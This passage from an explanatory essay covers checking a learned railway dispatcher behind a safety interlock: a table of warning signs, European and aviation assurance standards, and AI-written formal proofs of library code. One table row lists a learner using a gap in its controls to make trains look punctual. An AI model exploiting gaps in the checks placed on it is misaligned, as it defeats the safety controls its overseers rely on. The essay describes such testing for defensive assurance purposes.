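| Fall | Trains run later | Timidity | The size of the penalty and the time trains spend waiting |
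| Fall | Trains run more punctually | Cooperation, or use of a gap | A sample of the most successful runs |
| No change | Trains stand in new places | A hazard outside the control table | The track plan and reports from staff |

### What the standards ask for

European railway standards focus on how engineers develop safety software, which they sort into safety levels by the harm it could cause. The current standard, EN 50716, recommends formal proof. It also calls for an analysis of the effects of each change and, at the higher safety levels, for people other than the programmers to check the software. The learned dispatcher could stay outside the strictest requirements if the railway can show that the dispatcher's requests cannot cause a collision. The ambulance example shows why the railway needs to consider other hazards too.

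The aviation standard ASTM F3269 focuses on how the parts of a run time assurance system fit together. It allows an aircraft to use a function too complex to certify in the usual way, provided a switching filter protects it. The filter's monitor, switch and backup controller must meet the level of assurance required for the hazard.

Both approaches base the guarantee on the interlock, which makes sense for a learner whose policy keeps changing. But a certified interlock doesn't show whether the policy depends on it or how it redistributes traffic, so designers also need the tests described above.

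### Will AI make the proofs cheaper?

Frequent changes to an interlock are easier to manage if engineers can redo its proof quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), this project took a few weeks.

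The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash. They turned each test into a mathematical statement that the program would end normally for every input under 64 MB. Claude wrote the proofs, and a separate program called Rocq checked them. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the proofs total about 180 million lines, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

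The proofs cover 239 ways of calling the libraries, on a model of one type of processor running a single thread. They do not rule out other bugs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof for a program on x86, a processor family that is more common but harder to model. The proof is about compiled code, so it doesn't rely on the compiler, which may itself contain bugs.

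For the junction, similar methods could help show that the interlocking's compiled software matches its verified rules, and could help find the supporting invariants that experts now often write by hand. They may help less with checks that are already automatic, since SafeCap verifies a large British interlocking in minutes.

A proof that a program never crashes does not show that it never grants conflicting routes. Someone still has to state that property and decide which hazards belong in the control table. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. They work for a company that sells verification, but the crossing at signal 2 supports their point, because no proof of the original control table would have revealed the missing rule about the road.

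Keles (2026) adds in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a bug report is easy for people to check, but the definitions and machine models behind a proof are much harder. If an AI writes both the proof and the property, it may prove something too weak to be useful. Railway engineers can test for this by deleting a condition from the control table, as Winter and Robinson did, and rerunning the verification. If the proof still succeeds, either the condition was redundant or the property doesn't cover the hazard that the condition was meant to prevent.
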